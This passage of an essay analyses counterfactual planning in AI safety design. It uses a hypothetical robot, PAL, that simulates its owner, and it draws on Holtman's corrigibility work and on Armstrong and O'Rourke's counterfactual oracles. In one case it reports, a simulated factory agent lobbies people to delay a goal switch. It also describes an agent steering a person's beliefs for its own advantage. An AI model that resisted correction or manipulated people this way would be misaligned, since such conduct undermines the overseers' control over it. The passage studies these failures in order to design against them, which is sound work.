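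In PAL's diagram, one path runs from its route to Dave's belief that he is a copy, then to his help, then to the arrival time. The designers could cut the last arrow by scoring every plan as though PAL had driven the whole way. With the wet floor, saying nothing would then score 90, and either kind of speech 95, so PAL would set off along route B in silence. It would have no reason to provoke an epiphany or to lie to prevent one, which is a clear improvement on the penalty. It would also have no reason to explain itself, so the designers would have to require that separately.

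The same design makes the darkest reading of Holtman's story less plausible, in which PAL persuades everybody that they live in a simulation to make them easier to predict. The learning system fits the model to what happens, while the planner pursues a separate goal. The planner's score doesn't include prediction errors, so PAL gains nothing directly by making people predictable.

The drawback is that the agent plans for a future that it may know to be false. In his 2020 paper, Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and illustrates it with an agent that runs a simulated car factory. The agent builds petrol cars until people use an input terminal to switch its goal to electric ones, but it plans as if the switch will never come. In one run, it spends its last step before the switch building extra petrol-car machinery that it never uses. In another, it skips maintenance on its electric-car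 machinery, which breaks soon after the switch. Holtman compares the agent to a government office that hands out solar subsidies until the day the policy changes, even if everyone there knows that the policy is failing. He considers this blindness useful because an office that ignores the coming change does not lobby against it.

People inside an altered model can also notice the alteration. In a second version of the factory, the agent's calculations include an imagined future in which it ignores the terminal. The people in that future try to switch it to electric cars, see that it keeps building petrol cars, and conclude that something has broken. They then attack the factory and disable its petrol-car machinery. No real person has reason to do this, because the real terminal works.

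The imagined attack still affects what the real agent does. The design is meant to make the agent indifferent to the switch by crediting it with what it would have earned had its goal stayed the same. The attack makes that imagined future less valuable, so the switch leaves the agent worse off, and the agent has a reason to delay it. In the simulations, the agent lobbied people to wait when each attempt delayed the switch by 0.4 to 0.8 of a time step, but not when the delay was 0.3 of a step or less, or a full step or more. This fault resembles the one in PAL's house. Simulated people react to something that real people will never see, and the planner then treats real people differently.

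This suggests that PAL's designers should alter the score, which the copy can't see, and leave his surroundings alone. If they instead made the simulated PAL too heavy to lift, a copy who had carried it the week before would have much better evidence that he was in a simulation than route B gave him.

Even changing the score takes care. If PAL ignores all help, it will also ignore ordinary kindness, such as Dave holding a door open for it. To ignore only the help that comes from an epiphany, its designers would have to find that belief in the model. Holtman discusses editing a model that lists physical objects and their positions, where somebody could add a barrier or remove a weapon. A neural network may have no such entry for a belief. Collisions must still count whatever causes them, because Dave is just as hurt if he steps in front of PAL during an epiphany.

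### Answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle (unrelated to the reflective oracles described earlier) applies a similar idea to an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* to stop such an AI from choosing answers for their effect on the reader. A random event occasionally hides the answer from everybody, and an automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the AI for accuracy. When people see the answer, the AI gets no reward, so its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

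A small neural network was trained in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have made 6 without any prediction, the network learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when nobody read the predictions, but remained when people did, because the company then made 7.8. The only public forecast that would have come true is 10.5, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The design avoids the search for this fixed point by predicting what the profit would be if nobody read the prediction.

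This would suit PAL if Dave asked it for forecasts. It doesn't determine which route PAL should take, because PAL can't easily keep Dave from seeing it in a corridor, even if it keeps its forecast from him.

The design also shows why it matters whether an unusual event ever really happens. Holtman proposed a version in which the answers disappear only in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. He noted that the learning system would then have no records of how people react to a blank screen, although it might learn something from times when they read answers to unrelated questions. Also, if the simulated people are detailed enough, someone who has always had an answer and knows how the oracle works can take a blank screen as proof that he is simulated. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, real screens sometimes go blank too, so a blank screen doesn't prove that someone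 is simulated, and the oracle has real reactions to learn from.

Either version can fail if people use other predictors. If they respond to a blank screen by asking a second oracle, the first will predict a world in which they have read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn users not to ask another oracle when the screen is blank.

### Taking route B now and then

PAL can likewise make taking route B a real event by sometimes choosing it when the rollouts favour route A. It needs to do this anyway to correct errors like the false prediction of an attack, which it could not discover by taking only route A.

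Suppose PAL takes route B on one trip in 20, chosen at random. If Dave leaves PAL alone, this adds 1.5 seconds to the average trip. PAL has a 95% chance of trying the route at least once within 60 trips. PAL may not need many trials. If the copy attacks in 80% of rollouts and is accurate, there is less than a 1% chance that the real Dave will do nothing on the first three occasions.

If the prediction is right, the experiment will get PAL attacked. Holtman warns that random exploration can cause damage, and one of his designs turns exploration off whenever something has entered a protected zone around the agent's computer. PAL could similarly experiment only when it has room to stop and Dave is not carrying anything hot.

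*Embedded Agency* adds that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even unpredictable exploration can mislead the agent. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job would steal only as a rare, random experiment. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might not foresee the theft, or might excuse it as a one-off. Stealing would then look profitable, but the interviewer would never hire someone who stole routinely.

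PAL could make this mistake with Dave. In the first version of the coffee example, PAL runs one rollout of each route, and Dave helps if he is more than 75% sure that he is the copy. If PAL experiments by taking route B on one trip in 20, Dave is 95% sure he is the copy when he sees PAL there, so he helps, and each of these trips takes 30 seconds. PAL might conclude that route B is twice as fast as route A and start taking it every time. Dave would then be only 50% sure, so he would stop helping, and the trips would take 90 seconds. The experiments correctly measured how Dave reacts when PAL rarely takes route B, but to find out how he reacts when PAL always takes it, PAL would have to keep taking it until Dave was used to it.

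### Telling Dave about it

Holtman suggests mentioning the experiments in the manual to make Dave less suspicious. This easily passes the test because an accurate copy of Dave has read the manual too, so the copy and the original have the same beliefs. Erasure would make their beliefs differ.

But occasional experiments are weak reassurance. One trip in 20 lowers Dave's confidence that he is the copy only from 100% to 95%. To bring his confidence below 75%, PAL would have to take route B on more than one trip in three. Dave would then not interfere, and the average trip would take a little over 70 seconds. But PAL does best just below that frequency, as noted earlier, because Dave then helps every time. If PAL could choose the frequency, it would therefore pick one at which the epiphanies continued. If the designers want to prevent them, they have to set the frequency themselves.

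PAL can reassure Dave with less delay by running fewer rollouts. Suppose PAL simulates him on route B on only one trip in 20, and also takes that route on one trip in 20. Dave then has one simulated sighting of PAL for every real one, so he is 50% sure that he is the copy and leaves PAL alone. The average trip takes 61.5 seconds, compared with more than 70 if PAL simulates him every time. On the other 19 trips, PAL could reuse an earlier result or use a crude model of a pedestrian. A crude model can't work out that it is being simulated, and it may be good enough for keeping out of Dave's way in a wide corridor.

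There is also a moral reason to simulate less. A copy detailed enough to have an epiphany may matter in its own right, and PAL discards each one as soon as it has a score. Arbital's *Mindcrime* discusses this problem. The term, suggested by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers cases in which an AI does harm through its own thinking, for example because it contains conscious beings who suffer. The copy would matter if it were a person, even if it weren't the same person as Dave. In *Nonperson Predicates*, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a test to identify programs that are definitely not people. It could miss many harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Arbital expects such a test to be very hard to find, partly because nobody knows which properties make a program a person. In the comments on that page, AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a capable AI could recognise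 doubtful cases and avoid them or ask about them. Yudkowsky replied that it might have to simulate people just to learn which cases were doubtful. Holtman mentions possible obligations to simulated people but leaves them outside the scope of his paper. Without a reliable test, PAL's designers can at least reserve detailed copies for decisions that a cruder model of Dave would get wrong.
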